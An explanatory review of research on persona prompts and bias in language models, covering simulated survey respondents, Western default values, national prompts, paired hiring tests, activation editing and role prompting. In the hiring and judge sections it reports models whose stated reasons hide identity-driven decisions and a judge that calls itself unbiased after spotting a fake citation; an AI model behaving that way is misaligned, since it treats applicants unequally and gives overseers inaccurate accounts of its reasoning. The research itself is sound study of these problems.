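After rewording, the safest course is to measure the attributes again. With 32 test questions per attribute, estimating new gains while penalising large departures from the old ones predicted better than adjusting the old pattern in 11 of 12 tests. With only eight questions, adjusting the old pattern predicted better in 11 of 12, probably because new estimates for every attribute were too noisy.

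### Stronger responses and accurate ones

Zhou and colleagues separately examined whether persona effects resemble real differences between people, which the results above don't show. They used 84 Pew questions and groups defined by age or sex. In eight comparisons between versions of a model, they selected the version whose answers differed most between groups and the version that best matched human answers, then compared the two on new questions.

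Error here is the −ln p penalty used in pre-training, averaged over people's real answers. A 50/50 guess has an error of 0.69. In six of the eight comparisons, the more responsive version had a higher error, by 0.15 to 1.26. The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so the study can't separate the effect of responsiveness from the other effects of post-training.

Most of the extra error came from overconfidence, which temperature calibration can correct. This method divides all of a model's log odds by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit some human answers. Suppose 60% of real tenants and 30% of real landlords support the rent cap. The post-trained model in the earlier example predicted 75% and 10%, but dividing its log odds by 2.5 gives 61% and 29%. In the real comparisons, after calibration, choosing the more responsive version added 0.005 or less to the error.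 Survey results for 32 questions were enough to set the temperature.

Calibration can't correct a model that has the groups in the wrong order. If the model predicts that landlords support the cap more than tenants do, dividing the gap by 2.5 shrinks it but leaves landlords ahead. To see how common this error is, Zhou and colleagues identified 141 differences between groups, such as married and unmarried people, in half of the survey's respondents. The other half showed a difference in the same direction 95% of the time. The post-trained models matched the direction 57% to 70% of the time, and three of the seven were not clearly better than chance. The base models did about as badly, so post-training is probably not the main cause.

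These are small models, but larger ones also exaggerate what a persona's identity implies. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave demographic prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, then calculated how much of the variation in answers lay between groups and how much within them. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulations. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

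This strong response to demographics did not help the models predict individuals' answers. On the American questions, the best model was right 58.9% of the time, the same as a table of the usual answers from people with similar demographics. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

Someone who looked only at the totals could easily miss the exaggeration. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer, three of the four came close to the overall human distribution on both surveys. But a campaign that used the simulations to find the group most favourable to its position would have chosen the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones.

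## Whether naming a country corrects a Western default

People often name a country in a persona because they want answers that would suit a place such as Jordan or India, and a model's default views tend to be closer to those of Western countries.

### Comparing a model with whole countries

Researchers look for a model's default viewpoint by asking it survey questions without saying who should answer, then comparing its answers with those of people in many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did this with 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They recorded the probability that an Anthropic model gave to each option. They then calculated the model's similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square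 root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence), averaged over the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used only ten questions, on matters such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A model's answers give it a position on the same map, and its distance from a country is the length of the straight line between them:

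d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

The paper, later updated to include GPT-4o, placed five GPT models among 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

### What a Western default is

A model with a Western default gives answers closer to those of some Western countries than to those of most other countries, but it doesn't necessarily answer like an average Westerner. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave a probability of 1.35% to choosing a strong economy over a good democracy. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy, so the model was closer to Americans than to Russians but far from both.

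Some models from non-Western companies show the lean too. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map test with twelve models, including four from China. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in its self-expression half. "Western" only loosely describes some of them, though, because two small Qwen models scored so high on secular values that they landed above the top of the chart.

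A model's exact position is unreliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative, Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study (2.42). They also found that, for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the noise from random sampling and rewording was larger than the differences between models. This makes it hard to say which of two models is more Western, but it doesn't undermine the broader finding, because the friendly and combative tones on average moved the models further towards self-expression values. The evidence supports placing GPT-4o's default closer to northern Europe than to Jordan, but not matching it to a specific country such as Finland.

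### Early tests of national prompts

Durmus and colleagues added "How would someone from [country] respond to this question?" to the prompt for six countries. The model's answers generally became most similar to those of the country named, but some moved much too far. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the prompt named Russia, this rose to 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians gave that answer, so the model's figure went from 30 percentage points too low to 43 too high.

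The model's justification for its answer was traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality. But about 31% of Americans also called it unacceptable, so this justification explains a national difference that hardly appears in the survey.

Tao and colleagues told each GPT model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country, then measured how far its answers were from that country's real position.

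| | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. The distances from Andorra, Switzerland and Luxembourg rose similarly. GPT-4o's default answers happened to resemble those of Finns, but it imitated a Finn poorly when asked to, so a default close to a country's views is no evidence that the model represents that country well. The distance from Taiwan, which was not close by default, also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94.

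In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve GPT-3.5's answers by prompting it to reason about the respondent's circumstances. The prompt told the model to consider the person's cultural context, social and economic background and experiences, and to look at the culture as both an insider and an outsider would. The researchers simulated 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans, matched on sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then counted how often the model gave the same answer as the real person, leaving out cases where the matched Egyptian and American agreed.

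GPT-3.5's exact matches with Egyptians rose from 24.4% to 28.4%, and the fit varied less across social classes and levels of education. The ordinary prompt had let the model give only the number of its answer, so some of the gain may come from letting it reason at all. GPT-3.5 still matched Egyptians far less often than it matched Americans with an ordinary prompt (about 40%).

### Naming a country or writing in its language

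Someone in Cairo may never think to name Egypt in a prompt, but will probably write in Arabic. If language alone made a model's answers reflect the views of the people who speak it, users would partly correct the Western default just by writing in their own language.

The early evidence was mixed. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people in the corresponding countries. For example, 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent people from calling for violent protests. The model's answer matched this majority when it was asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, but supported free speech when the same question was asked in Turkish with no country named.

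AlKhamissi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched 28.6% of Egyptians' answers when used in Arabic and 23.4% in English. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text, did slightly worse in Arabic than in English. AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English, matched Egyptians better than Llama 2 in Arabic (30.6% against 23.3%) but matched Americans less well in English (29.9% against 37.4%).

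This comparison suggests that training text contributes to the default. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that explanation, partly because the Chinese models they tested lean the same way. They also point out that a smaller AceGPT model did not move towards Arab countries. But that model refused to answer the question on national pride, so it had no valid position on the map and can't show which way the training moved its views.

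The best recent comparison is *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in the languages of 13 countries, either without naming a country or with one of three added sentences. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to those of real people, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

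| Prompt, in the country's language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan." | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language had almost no effect or made the results worse. Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three sentences. Even so, GPT-5.4's average distance fell only from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because the study compared a single answer with a country's whole distribution of answers.

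The small effect of "I am from Jordan" is not necessarily a fault, because a person who mentions where they are from has not asked for the average opinion in that country and may well disagree with it.

The forecasts improved most for countries whose values differ visibly from the default, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on questions about religion. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's answers moved further from all three. Questions about trust in institutions were also difficult. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and missed the unusually high trust that people report in China. Naming a country therefore seems to correct large and widely known differences better than subtle ones.

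The prompt's language could still matter once the prompt names a country, but the evidence conflicts. On World Values Survey questions, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found signs that a model adopts a nationality better when prompted in the matching language. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested a model that gives only probabilities and found that its Saudi and American personas differed less in Arabic than in English.

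### What the country's name contributes

If a model knew how people in a country differ, describing each respondent more fully should improve on the country's name alone. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this with 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated national averages with the real ones. These are the median results for Qwen 2.5-7B:

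| Information used | Correlation with real national averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts, including politics, education and income | 0.44 |
| No model: the average of neighbouring countries' real answers | 0.55 |

Naming the country accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding further facts did not consistently improve it. Adding a person's politics or socioeconomic position to a short profile made the national averages slightly worse.

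Within each country, the simulated answers had almost no relation to those of the real individuals. The median correlation between them was at most 0.028, whereas a simple regression using five demographic facts reached 0.21. When Wang reran the same prompts, 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random, so two simulated Finns gave different answers mostly by chance, not because one was older or more conservative.

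Wang also tested prompts that named the wrong country for a respondent. On questions whose answer scales ran in the expected direction, the model's answers correlated with those from the respondent's real country at 0.56 when the prompt named that country, 0.40 when it named none and 0.34 when it named a wrong one. The model was therefore using the name, but this test can't show whether it drew on knowledge of surveys or on national stereotypes.

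Some apparent cultural errors came from the format of the questions. On 11 of the 42 questions, the model tended to rank countries backwards. The worst was the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. Ten of the 11 had scales on which a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only a range such as "1-5". In a follow-up on 22 questions, explaining in the prompt what the two ends of the scale meant removed the gap between these questions and the others. Anyone who tests a model's knowledge of a country should first check that the model interprets the scale correctly.

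The neighbours' average estimated the level of opinion much more accurately than the model did. Its typical error was 0.056 of the scale's length, compared with 0.180 for the model, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Calculating this average requires survey data from nearby countries, but a researcher who can check a European simulation against real data usually has that already.

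Wang tested only two small models, with English prompts and European respondents. Larger models may know more about differences within a country.

### A closer average with the wrong people

A prompt can correct a model's average answer for a country without making the model represent the country's people any better. In this invented example, half of a country's people are under 40 and half are over 40, and the figures show the share who call religion very important.

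| | Under 40 | Over 40 | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Model, no country named | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model, country named | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Naming the country makes the national figure exactly right. But the error for younger people is still 20 points, and they now appear too religious instead of too secular. Someone designing a service for young people there would be no better off, and might be more confident because the national figure was right.

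The simulated residents also tend to be too alike. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on ten countries. With only the country named, answers varied far less than real people's. They then built personas from the values that real respondents had expressed in the survey. These personas reduced the error in national averages, especially for countries such as Ghana, and adding nationality to them made only a modest difference. The country's name in an ordinary prompt may be a crude substitute for the values of particular people. But learning those values requires a survey in the country, and the personas' answers still varied too little until the researchers adjusted them using human data.

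This uniformity can exaggerate the differences between countries, as it can between other groups. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, as a percentage of the same figure for real people. With four open-weight models and two questionnaires, prompts that gave only the country produced differences of 184% to 501% of the real size. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also tested larger models, using World Values Survey questions. In nearly every case, the answers of two Claude models were more closely tied to country than real people's answers are.

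One of the more detailed persona methods that Chae and colleagues tried understated the differences between countries, producing differences only 14% to 59% as large as the real ones. It drew each persona's traits from the same list whatever the country, which probably diluted the effect of nationality. Yet this method usually came closest to each country's real distribution of answers, so a researcher who chose a prompt by that measure alone could miss how much it shrank the differences between countries.

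### Group differences with current models

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 can predict how groups within European countries differ from the national result. Each model received the real national distribution of answers to a question and estimated the distribution for a group, such as an age band. For 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, Imam checked whether the model had shifted its estimate away from the national result in the right direction.

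The Claude models were right 79.3% to 82.9% of the time, depending on the version and the prompt. A statistical model that applied each group's usual difference from the national figure was right 76.8% of the time, and a language model that Imam trained for the task scored 84.3%. For 14% to 20% of the differences, Claude gave the national figure unchanged, and Imam counted each of these answers as half right.

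Imam founded the company that sells simulations based on the trained model, and has not released the model or named its data sources. These are reasons to be cautious about the 84.3%, but Imam had no obvious motive to exaggerate Claude's results. Claude's lead over the statistical model is small for a test of this size.

The results are more encouraging than Wang's, but the task was easier. Claude already had the correct national figure, so it didn't have to overcome a Western default. Predicting the direction of a group difference is also much easier than predicting a person's answer. If 55% of older people and 45% of younger people support a policy, a model can get the direction right every time but would still be wrong about 45% of individuals if it guessed their views from their age.

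## Whether instructions and context remove unequal treatment

A simulation that misjudges a group mainly misleads the people who rely on it, but when a model screens tenants or job applicants, its errors can keep someone from getting a flat or a job. This unequal treatment is the third form of inherited bias, and the simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair.

### Paired tests

A paired test gives a model the same case twice and changes only a cue to the person's identity, such as a name or pronoun. In an invented example, a letting agent's model sees 100 applications under a man's name and again under a woman's. It accepts 12 of them only under the woman's name and 4 only under the man's, and decides the other 84 the same way both times. The gap in acceptance rates is:

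(12 − 4) / 100 = 8 percentage points

One flipped decision is weak evidence that the cue matters, because any small change in wording can tip a borderline case. But random flips should go both ways about equally often, so a clear imbalance over many pairs shows that the cue affects the decisions. Treatment can still be arbitrary when the gap is zero. If ten decisions flipped each way, there would be no gap, but changing the name would still have changed the outcome of 20 applications.

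Early results with instructions were encouraging. Tamkin and colleagues ran tests like this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), using short, model-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. Telling the model that it was important not to let race, gender or age influence the decision largely removed the differences. Ganguli and colleagues found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) that large post-trained models gave less biased answers when told to avoid stereotypes.

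Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) later found in *DeFrame* that such results can depend on how a question is put. They added a reversed version of each of Tamkin and colleagues' decisions, so that "no" became the favourable answer instead of "yes". Without any fairness instruction, Gemma-3-12B favoured non-binary people over men in one version and men over non-binary people in the other. If a man had a 50% chance of the favourable answer, a non-binary person would have about a 55% chance in the first case and a 44% chance in the second. Earlier debiasing prompts, including those of Ganguli and colleagues, did well on a standard test of stereotypes, but on these decisions they sometimes reduced the bias and sometimes increased it. Most of the models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

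### Adding a company's careers page

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested instructions in a more realistic hiring task. They took just over a hundred real IT résumés and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
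- an emphatic warning from Tamkin and colleagues, which also forbids favouring disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on fairness, which says that favouring either race replaces one bias with another

They then added a company's name and the description of its culture from its public careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose to interview Black candidates than white ones, averaged over the four instructions.

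| | Simple prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Gender gaps followed a similar pattern, favouring women, but were generally smaller. GPT-4o was an exception to the good results with simple prompts, already favouring women by 3.9 points.

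No instruction was best for every model. When the prompt included the company details, Mistral's remaining gap was 4.1 points with Tamkin and colleagues' warning and 14.9 with the request to check for hidden assumptions. Gemini's was 10.8 points with the warning and 5.4 with the request.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision seemed to help at first, as Gemini's racial gap almost disappeared with Meta's details in the prompt. But when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gap returned, at 7.4 points. Karvonen and Marks conclude that nobody can reliably predict how such details will interact.

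The gaps tended to be larger when the models rejected more people, which may explain part of the pattern. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates for interview with the simple prompt and 40% with the company details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, acceptance rates can't differ much between groups. With the legal reminder and Meta's details, Mistral accepted 30% of white candidates and 44% of Black ones. A preference of the same strength, measured in log odds, would raise an acceptance rate of 90% only to about 94%. But with the simple prompt and the same reminder, Mistral accepted exactly 90% of each group, so high acceptance rates can't be the whole explanation. An employer who rejects most applicants should still test a model at a similar rejection rate.

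Large gaps remained when the prompt included an instruction. Karvonen and Marks report no results without one, so their experiment doesn't show whether the instructions narrowed the gaps.

### Whether the bias is inherited

"Inherited" suggests that a model has absorbed the prejudices of the people who wrote its training text. A preference for Black and female candidates doesn't fit that description well, because the stereotypes usually blamed for hiring discrimination favour white men.

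The praise of diversity in Meta's company text does not explain the preference. The preference was about as strong after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, and it also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. The models were also not simply reading a call for fairness as a request to help minorities, because Claude Sonnet 4 still favoured Black candidates by 7.1 and 9.6 points under two instructions that explicitly ruled that out.

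Karvonen and Marks tested only post-trained models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the bias. But the hiring study by Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, so most of the bias probably comes from developers' adjustments at that stage. Those adjustments may have overcorrected for prejudice in the training text, though neither study tests this.

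The preference for minorities is not universal either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. Across 18 models, Chinese men did best, and Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. Some of the activities, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to a job, but the Chinese version still won most often when only the languages differed. One possible reason for the contrast is that post-training has concentrated on American categories of race. The two studies also used different cues and prompts, and the Singapore prompts had no anti-bias instruction.

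### Colleges and stated reasons

The Singapore study shows that deleting names does not make a résumé anonymous to a model. Karvonen and Marks found the same with colleges. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included Meta's details and the usual instructions, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points on average.

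Colleges also differ in prestige and curriculum, so race may not be the only influence. The best evidence that race matters is that editing the models' internal representation of it, learned from other material, removed most of the gap.

An employer may not be able to catch such bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. Its longer reasoning never mentioned identity either.

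In one pair, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, though their résumés were the same. It noted that Williams's experience was all in government but called the skills transferable, while it counted Baker's government background and lack of modern technology experience against him. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a manager who reviewed one application at a time would have no reason to object.

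Asking the models for reasons did not make the Singapore results fairer either. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew slightly on average, though it shrank for some models.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

An instruction asks a model to ignore race. Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race from the model's activations. They ran Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios through a model, averaged the activations for each racial group, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race. After some rescaling, this gives a vector u of length 1. They then changed every activation vector v as follows:

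v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If white candidates average 2 and Black candidates average 6, the edit sets every candidate's position to 4 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. They made the same edit for gender, at every layer of the model and for every token.

In four open-weight models, this kept the gaps, averaged over the four instructions, below 2.5 points in all the realistic settings. Single combinations were sometimes worse, and Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction. The directions came from short invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés, including those that indicated race only through a college.

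The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards, so the edit also made this model less strict.

This method requires access to a model's internals, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have. Anyone using it also has to decide in advance which traits to remove. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders.

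### Indirect cues and worked examples

Developers have focused most on race and gender. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of traits, including caste, religion and social class. They adapted BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people, such as which of them has trouble remembering things. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give the answer, so the correct response is "unknown".

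BBQ names the groups openly, for example as an old man and a younger one. Vedula and colleagues replaced these labels with cues such as "Person A has wrinkles", and kept only the cues that human annotators reliably linked to the same group. Their bias score for ambiguous questions is:

bias = (share of answers that name a person) × (2s − 1)

If a model names someone 73% of the time and 71% of those answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.73 × (2 × 0.71 − 1), or about 0.31.

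Across eight open-weight models, bias averaged 0.31 with indirect cues, compared with 0.05 when the question named the groups. An instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes reduced the 0.31 to 0.13, and adding five worked examples reduced it to 0.06. Bias about caste was much more persistent, falling from 0.60 to 0.23 with the examples. Three commercial models averaged only 0.03 to 0.10 without the instruction or examples.

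The examples came from the benchmark itself. They raised the share of correct "unknown" answers from 27% to 89%, so they may mainly have taught the models when to decline to answer. This benefit may not carry over to hiring, because an employer with one vacancy and two applicants can't answer "unknown".

### Judges, graders and invented people

Developers often have a model judge which of two answers is better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning the judge about a particular bias helps. The biases concerned features of the answers, such as their length or order, not groups of people. The warning helped most when the wrong answer cited made-up authorities. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 90.6% of the time with the warning and 78.8% without it, while Gemma 4 improved from 51.0% to 74.8%. Across three models and seven biases, the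 warning improved 13 of the 21 results and made seven slightly worse.

Having the judge review its own decision improved 20 of the 21, but it worked less well against false authority. Of the 106 cases Claude had got wrong, the review corrected 28 and the advance warning corrected 62. In the review, Claude often identified the citation as fake but still concluded that its judgment had been unbiased.

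Instructions look much weaker in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026). Two models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded student answers from 1 to 10 and were explicitly told not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The researchers had rewritten each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, or with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. These changes made little difference to grades in mathematics and programming. In essays, informal language lowered grades by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90.

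The researchers intended the rewritten essays to make the same arguments, but the human reference scores were assigned per question rather than per version. Some rewrites may have made an argument less clear, which would make a lower grade partly fair.

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, had models invent user profiles and measured how strongly a person's name, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation was associated with their class, education, job or interests. For example, many models often gave gay, lesbian and bisexual people creative jobs. An instruction to avoid stereotypes and make the profiles diverse did not significantly reduce any of the 16 associations. The test compared averages for at most a dozen models, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The study measured how models portray groups, not how they treat applicants, so the same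 instruction might still work in hiring.

### Where instructions seem to work

Some of these studies tested the same prompt with and without the instruction, and others did not.

| Study | Instruction | Compared with no instruction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks, simple prompt | Four anti-bias instructions | No | Racial gaps of 2 points or less |
| Karvonen and Marks, company details | The same four | No | Racial gaps of 2 to 12 points |
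| Vedula and colleagues | Be fair and avoid stereotypes | Yes | Average bias fell from 0.31 to 0.13 |
| Vedula and colleagues | The same, with five examples | Yes | Average bias fell to 0.06 |
| Yin and colleagues | Warning about one bias | Yes | Large gains against false authority, little change elsewhere |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Ignore writing style | No | Essays lost up to 1.9 points out of 10 |
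| Cao and colleagues | Avoid stereotypes | Yes | No significant change |

The grading study and the hiring study with company details show the most striking failures of instructions to remove bias, but neither included a version without the instruction. The instruction could have halved the bias in both studies and still left the gaps they found. So there is much stronger evidence that instructions don't remove all the bias than that they have no effect.

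Instructions to ignore a trait can fail when the text signals that trait indirectly. A model can follow an instruction to ignore age more easily when the text says "old man" than when it mentions wrinkles. But indirect cues can't explain why the simple and realistic prompts in the hiring study gave different results, because the names and pronouns were equally visible in both. The added context and the lower acceptance rate seem to matter more there.

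Whether the model has a clear alternative to the biased answer also seems to matter. In BBQ, it can answer "unknown", and the examples show when to do so. A judge can discount a citation and check the claim itself, and a grader can check the solution to an equation regardless of the student's grammar. But choosing the best tenth of applicants or grading an essay requires an overall impression, and it is much harder to tell how much of that impression comes from a name or a style. This explanation fits most of the results, but no study has varied these conditions one at a time.

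Anyone who relies on an instruction should therefore run a paired test on the complete prompt they intend to use, with and without the instruction, because a good result with a shorter prompt may not hold for the full one.

### Judging as someone else

A prompt can ask the model to judge from another person's point of view instead of telling it to be fair. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. The models were given either no persona or one of 21, such as a woman, a Muslim or a 15-year-old. Eleven of the personas made Mistral-Medium significantly more accurate, while 16 made Qwen3-32B significantly less accurate, and GPT-OSS-120B changed least.

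All three models rated posts as more harmful than human annotators did, with or without a persona. The most accurate personas were generally those that flagged fewer posts, which helps to explain the improvements. Mistral's best personas were the atheist, the white person and the person who is not lonely. These three were the best overall, on posts about race and on posts about religion, though loneliness has no obvious connection to either subject. If personas worked by adding the insight of an affected group, the best ones should have changed with the target of the post.

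A persona can also make a decision more arbitrary. One post said that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. GPT-OSS labelled the post hate speech when given the persona of a person with higher education, offensive when given a left-wing persona, and normal when given a right-wing one.

The hate-speech data did not record who the annotators were, so Yang and colleagues used two other tasks, film reviews and common-sense questions, to compare the models with real demographic groups. The models generally agreed more with older annotators than with younger ones. Giving a model a persona matching a group did not significantly improve its agreement with that group, and Qwen3-32B often did worse.

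Accurate context doesn't remove differences between personas either. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) asked four models to rate feelings such as fear, anger or confidence that they would have on reading a headline. The prompts used twelve personas that combined race, gender and age, and some included fact-checkers' verdicts that the headline was true or false.

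Labeling headlines as false made the ratings mostly positive in three of the four models. Without a persona, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "confident" for 22% of unlabeled false headlines and 99.6% of labeled ones. But in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and white personas, with and without labels, the models assigned more negative feelings to the Black persona. The difference also appeared on headlines unrelated to race.

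The label corrected a fact but did not ask for equal treatment, so this result is not evidence that anti-bias instructions fail. The study also doesn't show how real Black and white readers would feel about the headlines. However, a news service that used these personas as presenters could correct a false story for everyone and still have its Black presenters sound more worried about it than its white presenters.

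## Whether an assigned role changes how well a model reasons

Many people assign a persona simply to get better answers. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended this, with prompts such as "You are a world-class Python developer".

A role like this can change an answer's viewpoint, vocabulary, priorities and level of caution. It can't add knowledge, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. A model that never learned the melting point of an alloy won't know it after being told it is a metallurgist. At best, the role leads the model to use knowledge it already has but would otherwise leave out.

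### Why a role might help, and why it might not

Assigning a role made good sense for base models, which can continue a physics question as a physicist would or as a confused student would. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) recommended giving GPT-3 a familiar character or situation, such as a teacher talking to a student, which implies qualities that would take paragraphs to describe.

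A post-trained model answers as the Assistant, which already tries to be correct. In an invented example, physicists answer a question correctly 90% of the time and everyone else does so 40% of the time.

| | Chance that the model writes like a physicist | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no role | 20% | 50% |
| Base model, "You are a physicist" | 80% | 80% |
| Post-trained model, no role | 95% | 87.5% |
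| Post-trained model, "You are a physicist" | 100% | 90% |
| Post-trained model, "You are a layperson" | 0% | 40% |

The expert role raises the base model's score by 30 points but the post-trained model's by only 2.5. A role that implies ignorance can lower the post-trained model's score by much more.

A role might also change how a model works through a problem. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), role-play beat both a plain prompt and a request for step-by-step reasoning on most of twelve benchmarks. The paper suggests that playing a role leads the model to reason step by step without being asked. If so, the benefit should shrink in newer models, since many of them reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

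### Expert roles on difficult questions

Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. No role did significantly better than having none. Picking the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy, but chance could explain much of that gain, since someone who guesses 162 times at a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once. Methods for predicting the best role often did no better than choosing one at random.

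Basil and colleagues used harder questions and more recent models. Six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

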